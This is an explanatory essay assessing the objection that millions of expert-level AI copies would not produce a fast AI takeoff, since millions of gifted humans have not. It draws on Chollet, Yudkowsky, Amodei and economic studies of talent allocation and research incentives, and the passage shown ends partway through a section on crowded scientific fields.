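# The "millions of geniuses" objection to fast AI takeoff

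## What is the objection, and what does it assume?

Many forecasters expect progress in artificial intelligence to accelerate sharply once AI systems do research as well as human experts, because a company that has one such system can run millions of copies of it. (A copy is one running instance of a model, and all copies start with the same trained weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.) The "millions of geniuses" objection is that millions of artificial experts would not bring rapid progress, because the several million exceptionally intelligent people already alive have not. Ageing, most advanced cancers and Alzheimer's disease, for example, still have no cure.

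### Fast takeoff and the intelligence explosion

The objection is to fast takeoff, which here means a rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond all human experts within months or a few years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reserve "fast" for months, weeks or days and call a rise over years or decades slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary, uses a stricter definition. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he counts minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. So a rise that takes eighteen months is fast in the sense used here but moderate in Bostrom's. The difference matters because showing that AI copies could not transform the field over a weekend does not rule out their doing so in two years.

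The usual mechanism behind a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones.

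Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that economists commonly use for the loop. It is dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is AI capability, k is a constant and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement. If r equals 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and in the model A reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Growth would level off at some point, and people who use such models claim only that this may happen many orders of magnitude above the starting point. The objection therefore depends on r being low, so that more AI capability adds little to the speed at which AI improves, and it gains little from the fact that growth has to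 stop somewhere.

Ord also notes that in many recent models, A stands for efficiency, meaning how much expert-level work a given stock of computer chips can do. In these models, the AI workforce grows larger and cheaper, but no individual worker becomes smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that there is still no model of a true intelligence explosion. A labour explosion is more vulnerable to the objection than an intelligence explosion, because it depends entirely on the value of having more workers.

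Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, coined the best-known description of such a workforce, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields that can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and people. The computers that trained the model can run millions of instances of it, each reading and writing at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027, with motives that could be anything from perfectly obedient to alien.

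### Number, speed and quality

Amodei's country has three advantages over a human workforce: it has many workers, they think fast, and each thinks well. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier instalment of the reading guide, summarises Bostrom's view that these are distinct forms of superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work that divides into parts. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

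Adding workers is different from speeding one up, even though ten workers put in as many hours of labor as one worker at ten times normal speed. In the guide's example, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would. Extra workers help when the task can be split up, but they have to spend time communicating.

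A human institution cannot exchange a hundred slow employees for one fast one, but a company running AI can, within limits. In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, roughly estimates that the computers of about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. If the operator ran only 1 million copies, each could work at about 100 times human speed instead of about 5 times. These projections involve a good deal of guesswork (one input is that people think at about 100 tokens, or word-pieces, a minute). But the ability to trade copies for speed doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it partly avoids any problem that comes purely from having too many workers.

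Much of the case for rapid progress rests on quantity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the fact that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, their combined total must grow much faster than before. The essay concludes that this would be enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. That conclusion could be wrong even if the growth figures are right, because extra research labour might produce very little extra progress.

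The world's gifted people provide some evidence about how much the number of capable minds matters. They provide much less evidence about the effect of speed, because nobody has ever worked at a hundred times the normal human pace, and they provide evidence about the effect of quality only within the range of human ability.

### Chollet's essay and the 50,000

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, gave the objection its best-known form in a 2017 Medium essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet holds that intelligence is always specialised and always depends on its surroundings, including a body, an upbringing, a culture and tools. He argues that no single human brain has ever designed a mind more intelligent than itself, although billions have had the chance. Civilisation may eventually do so, but through the work of a very large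 number of people over a very long time.

Chollet then turns to exceptional people, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes at length. He grants that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70. But he says the relation breaks down past a certain point, and that no evidence suggests a person at 170 is more likely to make a large impact than a person at 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had 124. Chollet estimates that roughly 50,000 living people have IQs of 170 or higher, and asks how many of them will solve any problem a tenth as significant as Watson's.

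Chollet's count of people with an IQ of at least 170 is correct for one of the scales that IQ tests have used. Test-makers set the average score at 100 and fit scores to a bell curve, but they have used different standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. On a scale with a standard deviation of 16, a score of 170 is 4.4 standard deviations above the average. About one person in 165,000 scores that high, or roughly 50,000 people in a world of 8.2 billion, which matches Chollet's number. On the now more common scale with a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 650,000 does, and the total drops by three-quarters to around 12,000.

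Even that overstates how much anyone knows about the far tail. Test-makers calibrate a test on a few thousand people, who will usually include nobody at the one-in-165,000 level. A score of 170 is therefore an extrapolation of the curve, and tests have few questions hard enough to distinguish 160 from 170. Because of measurement error, and because people whose true level is around 155 greatly outnumber those at 170, many who score 170 once will score lower on a second test. Moving the assumed world average by five points in either direction also changes the headcount about fivefold. The looser figure of "millions" is much safer, because one person in 1,000 makes about 8 million people on any IQ scale. On the 15-point scale, that group begins at an IQ of about 146.

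A bigger problem for Chollet's passage is that the groups it compares differ so much in size. People with scores between 120 and 135 outnumber people above 170 by more than 10,000 to one. Even if someone above 170 were a thousand times likelier than someone in the lower band to make a discovery as important as Watson's, the lower band would still produce most of the discoverers. Feynman's and Watson's scores are therefore about what one would expect whether or not extreme ability helps. It would not prove much either if the 50,000 made few such discoveries. Discoveries on the scale of DNA are so rare that a group this small could produce none in a generation, even if its members were far likelier than other people to make one.

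Chollet had made a broader case five years earlier, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), that does not depend on IQ. Chollet observed that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century, while physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. The evidence on progress is Chollet's own impression, as the essay more or less admits. Chollet built a small simulation to explain the pattern. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort it requires, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort available, and each picks the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact that fits within that limit. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Early researchers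 take the important discoveries that need little effort, so even a rapidly growing number of later researchers only keeps progress steady.

The essay then applies the idea to an AI that improves itself. The first discovery takes time ΔT and has impact K. Each later discovery has less impact than the one before by a factor g, and the Nth has impact K/gᴺ. Accumulated knowledge speeds up the work through a factor f. Because the discoveries keep shrinking, total knowledge approaches a ceiling C, and the time per discovery levels off at ΔT/(C × f). Dividing impact by time gives a rate of progress of (C × K × f)/(ΔT × gᴺ), which falls towards zero as N grows.

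The stagnation follows from the assumption that every discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the last. The simulation is meant to support that assumption, but it draws on a closed pool of discoveries, and Chollet had no data on which to base its random distributions. He also concedes that progress could be exponential for a while at the start if the pool of big discoveries is large enough. That may be enough for a fast takeoff, because a two-year burst could leave AI far beyond every human expert even if progress then died away.

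### The argument in premises

People usually phrase the objection as a rhetorical question, which makes it hard to see where it might go wrong. Here is the argument written out.

1. The world already contains millions of very intelligent people.
2. Despite their efforts, many important problems remain unsolved and progress is slow.
3. So a large supply of intelligence is not enough for rapid progress.
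4. Whatever keeps that supply from producing rapid progress would hold back AI copies of expert ability to a similar degree.
5. A fast takeoff requires such copies to speed up AI research greatly.
6. Therefore millions of AI copies of expert ability would not bring about a fast takeoff.

The first premise is true if "very intelligent" means something like one in a thousand people. It does not show that there are millions of people at the level of a Nobel laureate, which is the level Amodei has in mind.

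The second premise is weaker than it looks. A list of unsolved problems leaves out the ones people have solved, so it can't show how quickly they are making progress. A better test would compare the actual rate of progress with the rate under a smaller supply of talent. One participant in the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5* proposed such a test, asking whether science would advance as quickly as it does today if the research establishment shrank to its size in the 1700s. It is hard to believe that it would. If it would not, extra minds do speed up progress, and the dispute is about how much.

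The objection depends most on the fourth premise, which applies a fact about people to machines. The fifth narrows the question in a way that objectors often miss, since curing Alzheimer's disease, for example, is not a step towards better AI. Aschenbrenner stresses that an intelligence explosion requires automating only one occupation, AI research, in which people read papers, write code and run experiments on computers. Very few of the world's 8 million most gifted people work in it. Situational Awareness estimates that perhaps a thousand people do most of the work on better algorithms at the leading laboratories. We therefore cannot infer what millions of AI researchers would do from the fact that millions of lawyers, surgeons and classicists have not sped up AI research.

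The third premise has a strong and a moderate version. The strong version is that intelligence hardly matters beyond a fairly ordinary level, so even a much cleverer AI would accomplish little more than a competent person. Chollet's comparison of IQs of 130 and 170 suggests this version. The moderate version is that intelligence helps, but other things limit how much. Chollet also defends this version in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, agreeing that one can speed up any problem-solving process and that self-improvement is real, but arguing that improving one part of a system makes some other part the constraint.

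The strong version has few defenders. Amodei, who thinks in terms of "returns to intelligence" that differ from task to task, rejects both the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little and the idea that it would transform the world in days. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful people who have raised the first idea as a concern, but doubts that either fully holds it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak shares much of Chollet's scepticism in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that intelligence alone seldom explains who changed history, but thinks that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. The moderate version is also closer to the rest of the critical literature. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge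 Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a paper of November 2026, surveys that literature and lists shortages of computing power, physical limits and limits on knowledge among critics' main reasons for doubting an explosion.

A moderate objector has to say what the other things are, because the fourth premise may hold for some of them and fail for others. One candidate is incentives, since pay, status and publications may steer gifted people away from the problems that matter most. Another is misdirection, in which able researchers work, often in good faith, on questions or approaches that yield little. Crowding could also waste talent, because researchers who work side by side duplicate one another's results or wait for one another. This loss is the parallel penalty. The last candidate is bottlenecks, which are inputs such as experiments or computing power whose scarcity limits what more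 intelligence can add. A copy may escape some of the human incentives because it doesn't need a salary, but it would still face bottlenecks such as the time a cell culture takes to grow.

James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, has put a version of the objection based on the tens of thousands of academics who do machine learning research. If more research effort would speed up AI so dramatically, why do they contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories? Bradbury's answer is that they lack the computing power to run the experiments that count. Aschenbrenner, who calls this perhaps the most compelling counterargument, argues in Situational Awareness that the academics' effort was largely misdirected. Until recently most of them did not work on large language models at all, and those who did lacked the laboratories' unpublished knowledge of which problems mattered. If Bradbury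 is right, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips, whereas if Aschenbrenner is right, a company could avoid most of the waste by telling its copies what to work on. Either explanation would account for the low academic contribution, so that evidence cannot settle which is correct.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has argued since the 1990s that self-improving AI could advance very quickly, answered Chollet within weeks. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) goes through the essay almost line by line. Its central point is that people differ little from one another. Humans, Yudkowsky writes, are "all compressed into one tiny little dot" among the minds that could exist. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times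 faster. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein could not have had much new mental machinery either, because of how sexual reproduction works. If a complex ability needs ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand has all ten (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024), which is too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and individuals differ only in smaller ways.

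If that is right, we can infer little about what a mind outside the dot could do from the distance between an ordinary scientist and the cleverest person alive. Yudkowsky points out that the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no primate could reach the Moon. Similarly, even the most gifted human could not have reinvented the accumulated strategy of the board game Go alone and then beaten the best players, but AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, did so in three days by playing against itself.

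The reply refutes one inference, that because the cleverest people achieve little more than clever people, a mind far cleverer than any person would also achieve little more. Programs have far surpassed people at Go, and this one counterexample is enough to show that human limits are not limits on minds in general. But Go is a favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and know for certain who won each one, whereas a drug researcher has to wait to see how patients respond. The example therefore doesn't establish how many other demanding activities are like Go.

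The reply is much weaker against the argument from number, because someone who doubts that millions of expert-level copies would accomplish much has made no claim about minds beyond the human range. Yudkowsky's remarks on number give that doubt some support. He cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of coordinated opponents as a sign that human minds combine badly, though he blames slow human speech for this and expects machines to combine better. He also agrees that recent science has progressed at a roughly linear pace, which he blames on bureaucracy. On speed, MIRI offers a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster and are given computers but no new physical experiments, and suggests that progress might go 50 times faster. That would be ample for a fast takeoff, but the figure of 50 is a guess.

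The gap matters because at the start of a takeoff the copies are, by definition, at about the level of human experts, and the far better minds that Yudkowsky describes do not exist yet. The copies have to build those minds or help people build them, and the objector doubts that they could do so quickly. Not everyone who expects rapid progress relies on better minds. The essay *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes an interview in which Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be that much more effective than 100 million geniuses. Anyone who agrees with Amodei cannot use Yudkowsky's answer and has to show that a very large number of very fast experts would be enough.

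## Why do so few gifted people work on the hardest problems?

One reason the world's millions of gifted people have not brought rapid progress may be that very few of them have ever worked on the hardest problems. A child in the top one in a thousand may grow up where no school teaches algebra. Another may become a tax lawyer, and another may go into science but spend a career on questions that reliably yield papers. The more gifted people there are who never work on the hardest problems, the less we can infer from slow progress about what millions of experts could achieve.

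### An illustrative funnel

A rough calculation shows how quickly the numbers could fall. The shares in the table and the figure of 300 hard problems are all illustrative assumptions.

| Stage | Share who remain | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Top one in a thousand of the world's population | – | 8,000,000 |
| Of working age | 60% | 4,800,000 |
| With the training of a researcher | 25% | 1,200,000 |
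| In research and not some other career | 25% | 300,000 |
| On a hard, important problem and not one that is easier to publish on | 10% | 30,000 |
| On any one of 300 such problems | 1 in 300 | 100 |

No stage in the table looks outlandish, but together they reduce eight million people to a hundred per problem. That number is sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling each of the shares for training, career and choice of problem would raise it to 800, and halving each would lower it to about a dozen.

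Counting the people who drop out may also exaggerate how much the world loses. If those who drop out at each stage are mostly the ones who would have contributed least, the remaining hundred contribute far more than a random hundred from the original eight million would.

### Training

Mathematics has an unusually good record of what becomes of gifted teenagers. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six pupils. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, papers and citations. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics. One percent spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the profession, and 0.2% won the Fields Medal, its most prestigious award.

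Most Olympiad contestants did not become mathematicians, but those with the highest scores were the most likely to. Each extra point was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of earning a doctorate and about 4% more citations. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. An Olympiad score reflects practice as well as innate ability, so these results do not directly test Chollet's claim that IQ stops mattering somewhere above 130. They are still hard to reconcile with the strong version of the objection, which holds that extra ability adds little beyond a fairly ordinary level. All these contestants were far beyond that level, and their scores still predicted how much they achieved.

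Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer papers and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were about 15 percentage points less likely to take a doctorate in mathematics, a large gap given that only 26% of rich-country contestants took one. They were no more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why. Universities in poorer countries may be worse, other careers may pay better, or the contestants may have cared less about mathematics than about the university places they could win with a medal.

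The loss from this gap is modest. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that if contestants from low- and middle-income countries had produced as much as equally talented contestants from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10% more papers and received about 17% more citations.

Much more talent is probably lost before anyone reaches an Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists, which is about ten times as many gold medals per head as in the rest of the world. The ratio exaggerates the difference in opportunity, because India and China can enter only six pupils each, the same as Luxembourg. But the results also omit children who never learned enough mathematics to enter.

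Large gaps also exist within rich countries. Agarwal and Gaule cite a 2019 study of American inventors by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, which found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as children born in Alabama. Unlike the Olympiad comparison, these figures cover children of all abilities. The study also found that children with higher mathematics scores in third grade were more likely to become inventors, so some of the gap may reflect differences that had already appeared by the age of eight or nine. The tenfold gap therefore does not measure wasted genius, but it does make it very unlikely that the world trains most of the people who could do research.

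### Careers

Gifted people who do get an education can choose among many careers. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argued in *The Allocation of Talent* that they choose the careers with the highest private returns, which may not be the ones where they do the most good. Unlike a great singer, whose talent suits one career, someone with general intelligence and energy could be among the best entrepreneurs, lawyers, officials or financial traders, and will tend to pick the occupation where being slightly better than others pays far more. Such occupations have large markets, let one person apply their ability across a large operation, and let that person keep much of the proceeds. Antoine Lavoisier, a founder of modern chemistry, for example, worked mainly as a tax collector.

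Murphy and colleagues were worried about rent seeking, which means gaining wealth by taking it from others rather than creating it. In their model, the level of technology in each period equals the previous period's level multiplied by the ability of that period's best entrepreneur. Suppose the ablest person has an ability of 1.05. If that person starts a firm, technology improves by 5% per period. If everyone with an ability above 1.03 goes into rent seeking, it improves by only 3%, and the loss compounds. Oddly, the same rule implies that a million more entrepreneurs exactly as able as the best one would not raise the growth rate. But Murphy and colleagues assumed the rule rather than deriving it from evidence, so it gives the objector little support.

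Murphy and colleagues' evidence comes from 91 countries and is fairly weak. They used the share of college students taking engineering as a rough measure of talent in productive work, and the share taking law as a rough measure of talent in rent seeking. Countries with ten percentage points more of their students in engineering grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster between 1970 and 1985, allowing for how rich they were in 1960. Countries with ten points more in law grew about 0.3 points a year slower, but that estimate was not statistically significant. Once they also allowed for investment, schooling, government spending and political upheaval, neither subject had a clear effect across the full set of countries. Law did have a significant negative effect among the 55 countries with more than 10,000 college students. Countries that train many engineers also tend to do other things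 that help growth, and lawyers do plenty of useful work, so we can't tell from these regressions how much growth the world loses when an able person picks law.

The claim that talented people have many other career options is much safer. Among Olympiad medallists from rich countries, Agarwal and Gaule found 26% working in university mathematics, 11% elsewhere in academia and 19% in industry. They could find no online profile for the rest. Even among these exceptional mathematicians, only a little over a third were identifiable academics. Some of the others may do research in companies, but 25% does not look too low as the share of people with more general gifts who do research.

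There is better evidence that it matters who does which job. In 1960, white men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers. By 2010 they made up 62%, as women and black men entered professions that had largely shut them out. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh et al., 2019) estimates that the better allocation of talent across occupations explains between 20% and 40% of the growth in American market output per person over those fifty years. The estimate comes from a model that assumes the groups' innate talent for these professions did not change relative to one another, and it covers output across the whole economy rather than discoveries. Still, it would be surprising if putting able people in the right jobs had such a large effect on the economy and almost none on research.

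### When employers can measure only one task

A gifted person who becomes a scientist still has to choose what to work on. If they spend six years on a hard problem without a result, their university cannot easily tell whether they are close to a breakthrough or getting nowhere. Universities therefore tend to reward things they can count every year, such as papers or citations, as a proxy for discoveries.

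The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard analysis of this situation in 1991. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others, and the employer decides how much pay depends on each measurement.

Suppose a scientist splits a 40-hour week between routine papers and a hard problem. The scientist enjoys both but tires of each, so the next hour on either brings 40 points of satisfaction minus the hours already spent on it that week. On a flat salary, the scientist spends 20 hours on each. The university then introduces a reward worth 20 points for each hour spent on papers. The scientist shifts time to papers until the last hour on each activity is worth the same, which happens at 30 hours on papers (40 − 30 + 20 = 30) and 10 on the hard problem (40 − 10 = 30). Suppose also that an hour on the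 hard problem is worth three units to the world and an hour on papers is worth one.

| Reward per hour on papers | Hours on papers | Hours on the hard problem | Value to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The larger reward halves the value of the week, even though the scientist works as many hours as before and the university measures papers perfectly. The reward needed to make a scientist abandon the hard problem depends on their tastes, ranging from tiny for someone indifferent between the two activities to very large for someone who loves the problem.

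The example leaves out that a reward can also make people work harder overall, so rewarding the measurable task is not always a mistake. But Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary can be better than any bonus if the unmeasured task matters enough. Rewarding both tasks equally would restore the even split, but the only progress the university can reliably observe on the hard problem is a solution, which may take twenty years or never come. A scientist whose pay depended on it would bear a lot of risk.

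### What happens when the rewards differ

American biomedicine offers a fairly close test of these ideas, because two large funders treat similar scientists differently. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds a specific project with defined deliverables, usually for three to five years, and reviewers are unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, funds people rather than projects. It typically appoints them for five years, renews them at least once, and lets them change direction when an approach fails. Its investigators publish an average of 29 papers in their first five years but submit only five for review, so they have little to gain from writing more papers that are merely adequate.

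*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with Mario Capecchi, who had to risk his funding to do his best work. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers strongly advised him to drop the one on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and would have lost his funding if he hadn't got results in time. The work won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize.

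Azoulay and colleagues tested whether gentler terms produce more such work by comparing 73 scientists whom the Hughes institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended on ordinary grants. They dropped people with no good counterpart in the other group, weighted the prize winners to resemble the Hughes scientists before appointment, and compared how each group's output changed. In their preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1% for their year. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks. The gap in output opened only after four or five years, so a funder that judged the programme after three would have missed it.

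Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". But this belief may not account for the whole doubling. The institute did not choose scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. It also gave them generous budgets, and per dollar of funding they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper bound on the effect of the change in incentives on these scientists.

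Companies have their own reason to avoid slow research. A drug company usually files for a patent before its clinical trials, so each year of testing uses up a year of protection from competitors. If a patent lasts 20 years and a drug needs five years of other work before it reaches the market, a three-year trial leaves 12 years of protected sales, while a 12-year trial leaves three. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer are short because researchers soon learn whether patients live longer, but trials of early treatment or prevention can take many years.

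In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) used these differences in trial length to study private investment. They concluded that it favours shorter projects, apparently with a large loss in years of life. Williams told Manufacturing Chemist (*Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*) that firms put more into drugs "that take a short time to complete". Budish and colleagues suggest the fixed patent term and corporate short-termism as possible causes. Preventing cancer may also be harder than prolonging life at the end of it, which would discourage investment even under a perfect patent system. One remedy they examine is letting trials use an earlier sign of success than survival. That would shorten the wait, but the earlier sign would be another proxy, and a drug that improves it might not keep patients alive for longer.

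Universities do not usually depend on patents, but their scientists compete to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this competition in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database with objective measures of quality. They used what scientists would have known in advance about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures near the top in predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Teams also finished the top structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

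Controlling for complexity hardly changed the result, which suggests that the structures of important proteins weren't worse just because they were harder to get right. The link between importance and low quality was also weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Those groups cared much less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams'. Matt Clancy, who reviews innovation research in a newsletter, takes the difference as a sign that competition for prestige does not have to produce hasty work if researchers' incentives change.

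In the protein races, scientists crowded onto important problems and then hurried, which does not fit the idea that scientists shun such problems. Much of the damage was temporary, since later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The penalty for losing a race is also limited. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports Hill and Stein's finding that a runner-up's paper is nearly 20% less likely to reach a top journal and receives 21% fewer citations. Determining the structure of a known protein is also a well-defined project with a good chance of success. The rush to publish first may draw people to problems of that kind and away from problems that could take decades.

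Scientists might turn to harder problems if they no longer had to prove themselves. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) examines what mathematicians do after they win the Fields Medal. The medal is awarded every four years, and only to people aged about 40 or under, so some equally accomplished mathematicians miss it because of when they were born or what the committee prefers. Borjas and Doran compared 47 medallists with 43 such contenders, who were highly cited and had won other major prizes. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the medal. Afterwards the medallists published 0.9 to 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected, a drop of roughly 20%. They were also less likely to have years in which their papers were among the most cited in mathematics.

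About half of the drop came from medallists trying out unfamiliar fields, often outside pure mathematics. Some of that work may be valuable in ways that a database of mathematics journals misses. Even so, the drop is a problem for the view that rewards are all that keeps brilliant people from great discoveries. The Hughes scientists also gained freedom, but they produced more top papers. One difference is that Hughes investigators can lose their appointments, while Fields medallists keep the medal whatever they do next. The institute ended about 15% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remainder after the second, and achievement counted for much more at the second review. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups work in different sciences and at different stages of success, but it fits the view that people do their boldest work when someone will judge it eventually,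 but not too soon.

### How much do incentives explain?

Incentives probably explain much of why so few gifted people work on any one hard problem. Together with poor schooling, they could easily reduce a pool of millions to hundreds. They explain less of why the people who do work on such problems haven't solved them. The effects economists have measured within science are a fifth fewer papers after a Fields Medal, somewhat worse protein structures that later teams mostly repair, and at most about twice as many top papers under Hughes funding. These effects make it hard to believe that better rewards would make existing scientists ten times as productive.

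Azoulay and colleagues measured the doubling by counting papers among the most-cited 1%. Only 1% of papers can be in that group, so giving every scientist Hughes funding could not double the number of such papers per scientist, even if the true rate of discovery doubled. But all these studies follow people who had already succeeded in science. Recruiting people who never entered it could bring a much larger gain, though nobody has measured it. A doubling therefore seems a reasonable guess at the upper end of what better rewards inside science could achieve, with a further and very uncertain gain from bringing in more people.

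Some problems also stayed open for decades although anyone who solved them stood to win money and lasting fame. In 1908 a bequest from the German industrialist Paul Wolfskehl offered 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim from the 1630s about whole numbers. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. Over the next quarter of a century mathematicians solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture of 1904 about the shapes of three-dimensional spaces, though AI has since begun to solve famous problems that people had left open. Grigori Perelman, who proved the conjecture, had achieved a perfect score at the 1982 Olympiad, as Agarwal and Gaule note in *Invisible geniuses*, a column on their research. He turned down both the million dollars and a Fields Medal, so the prize can hardly have motivated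 him.

A large prize is a weaker incentive than it looks. If ten years of work give someone a one-in-fifty chance of winning $1 million, the prize is worth $2,000 a year on average, and a young mathematician who fails may have nothing to show a hiring committee. Wiles was already a professor at Princeton when he began his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he worked on it for about seven years in near secrecy. So the multitask model may explain why few professionals gave such problems their full attention. Famous open problems are also a biased sample, because problems that are solved quickly don't become famous for being unsolved.

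But a shortage of motivation cannot be the whole explanation, since generations of able mathematicians did try. Wiles started in 1986, after Ken Ribet had proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which belong to a different part of mathematics. Perelman completed a programme that Richard Hamilton had begun in 1982 using Ricci flow, a technique that gradually smooths out a curved space. A mathematician in 1910 had neither tool, however motivated. Better rewards might have drawn more people into mathematics and so produced the tools sooner. But Wolfskehl could not have offered a prize for Ribet's result, because nobody in 1908 knew that a proof of Fermat's theorem would involve elliptic curves.

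## Why do whole fields of able people go wrong?

Able researchers can spend decades on an unproductive approach even when they are sincere and the problem is important. This happened in research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused them, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none. Most researchers then gave up the idea and blamed excess acid. Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacterium responsible poorly. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, found it in most of their ulcer patients, and antibiotics now cure the ulcers it causes.

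*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) models how a field can go wrong without anyone behaving badly. Each simulated scientist uses whichever of two treatments currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. An unlucky run of early results can persuade everyone to abandon the better treatment, after which nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed sooner, but they settled on the worse treatment more often than groups with fewer links. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this difference appears mainly when the two treatments are hard to tell apart. Many open scientific questions probably involve options that are hard to tell apart, since the easy comparisons get settled early.

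### Crowded fields and cautious choices

Researchers in large fields may also struggle to notice good ideas that have already been published. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected a large number of papers to hurt new ideas in two ways. Readers who couldn't keep up would judge a paper by its resemblance to famous ones, which would push authors to present their work as an extension of something well known. When many new ideas arrived at once, they would compete for attention before any of them could build a following.

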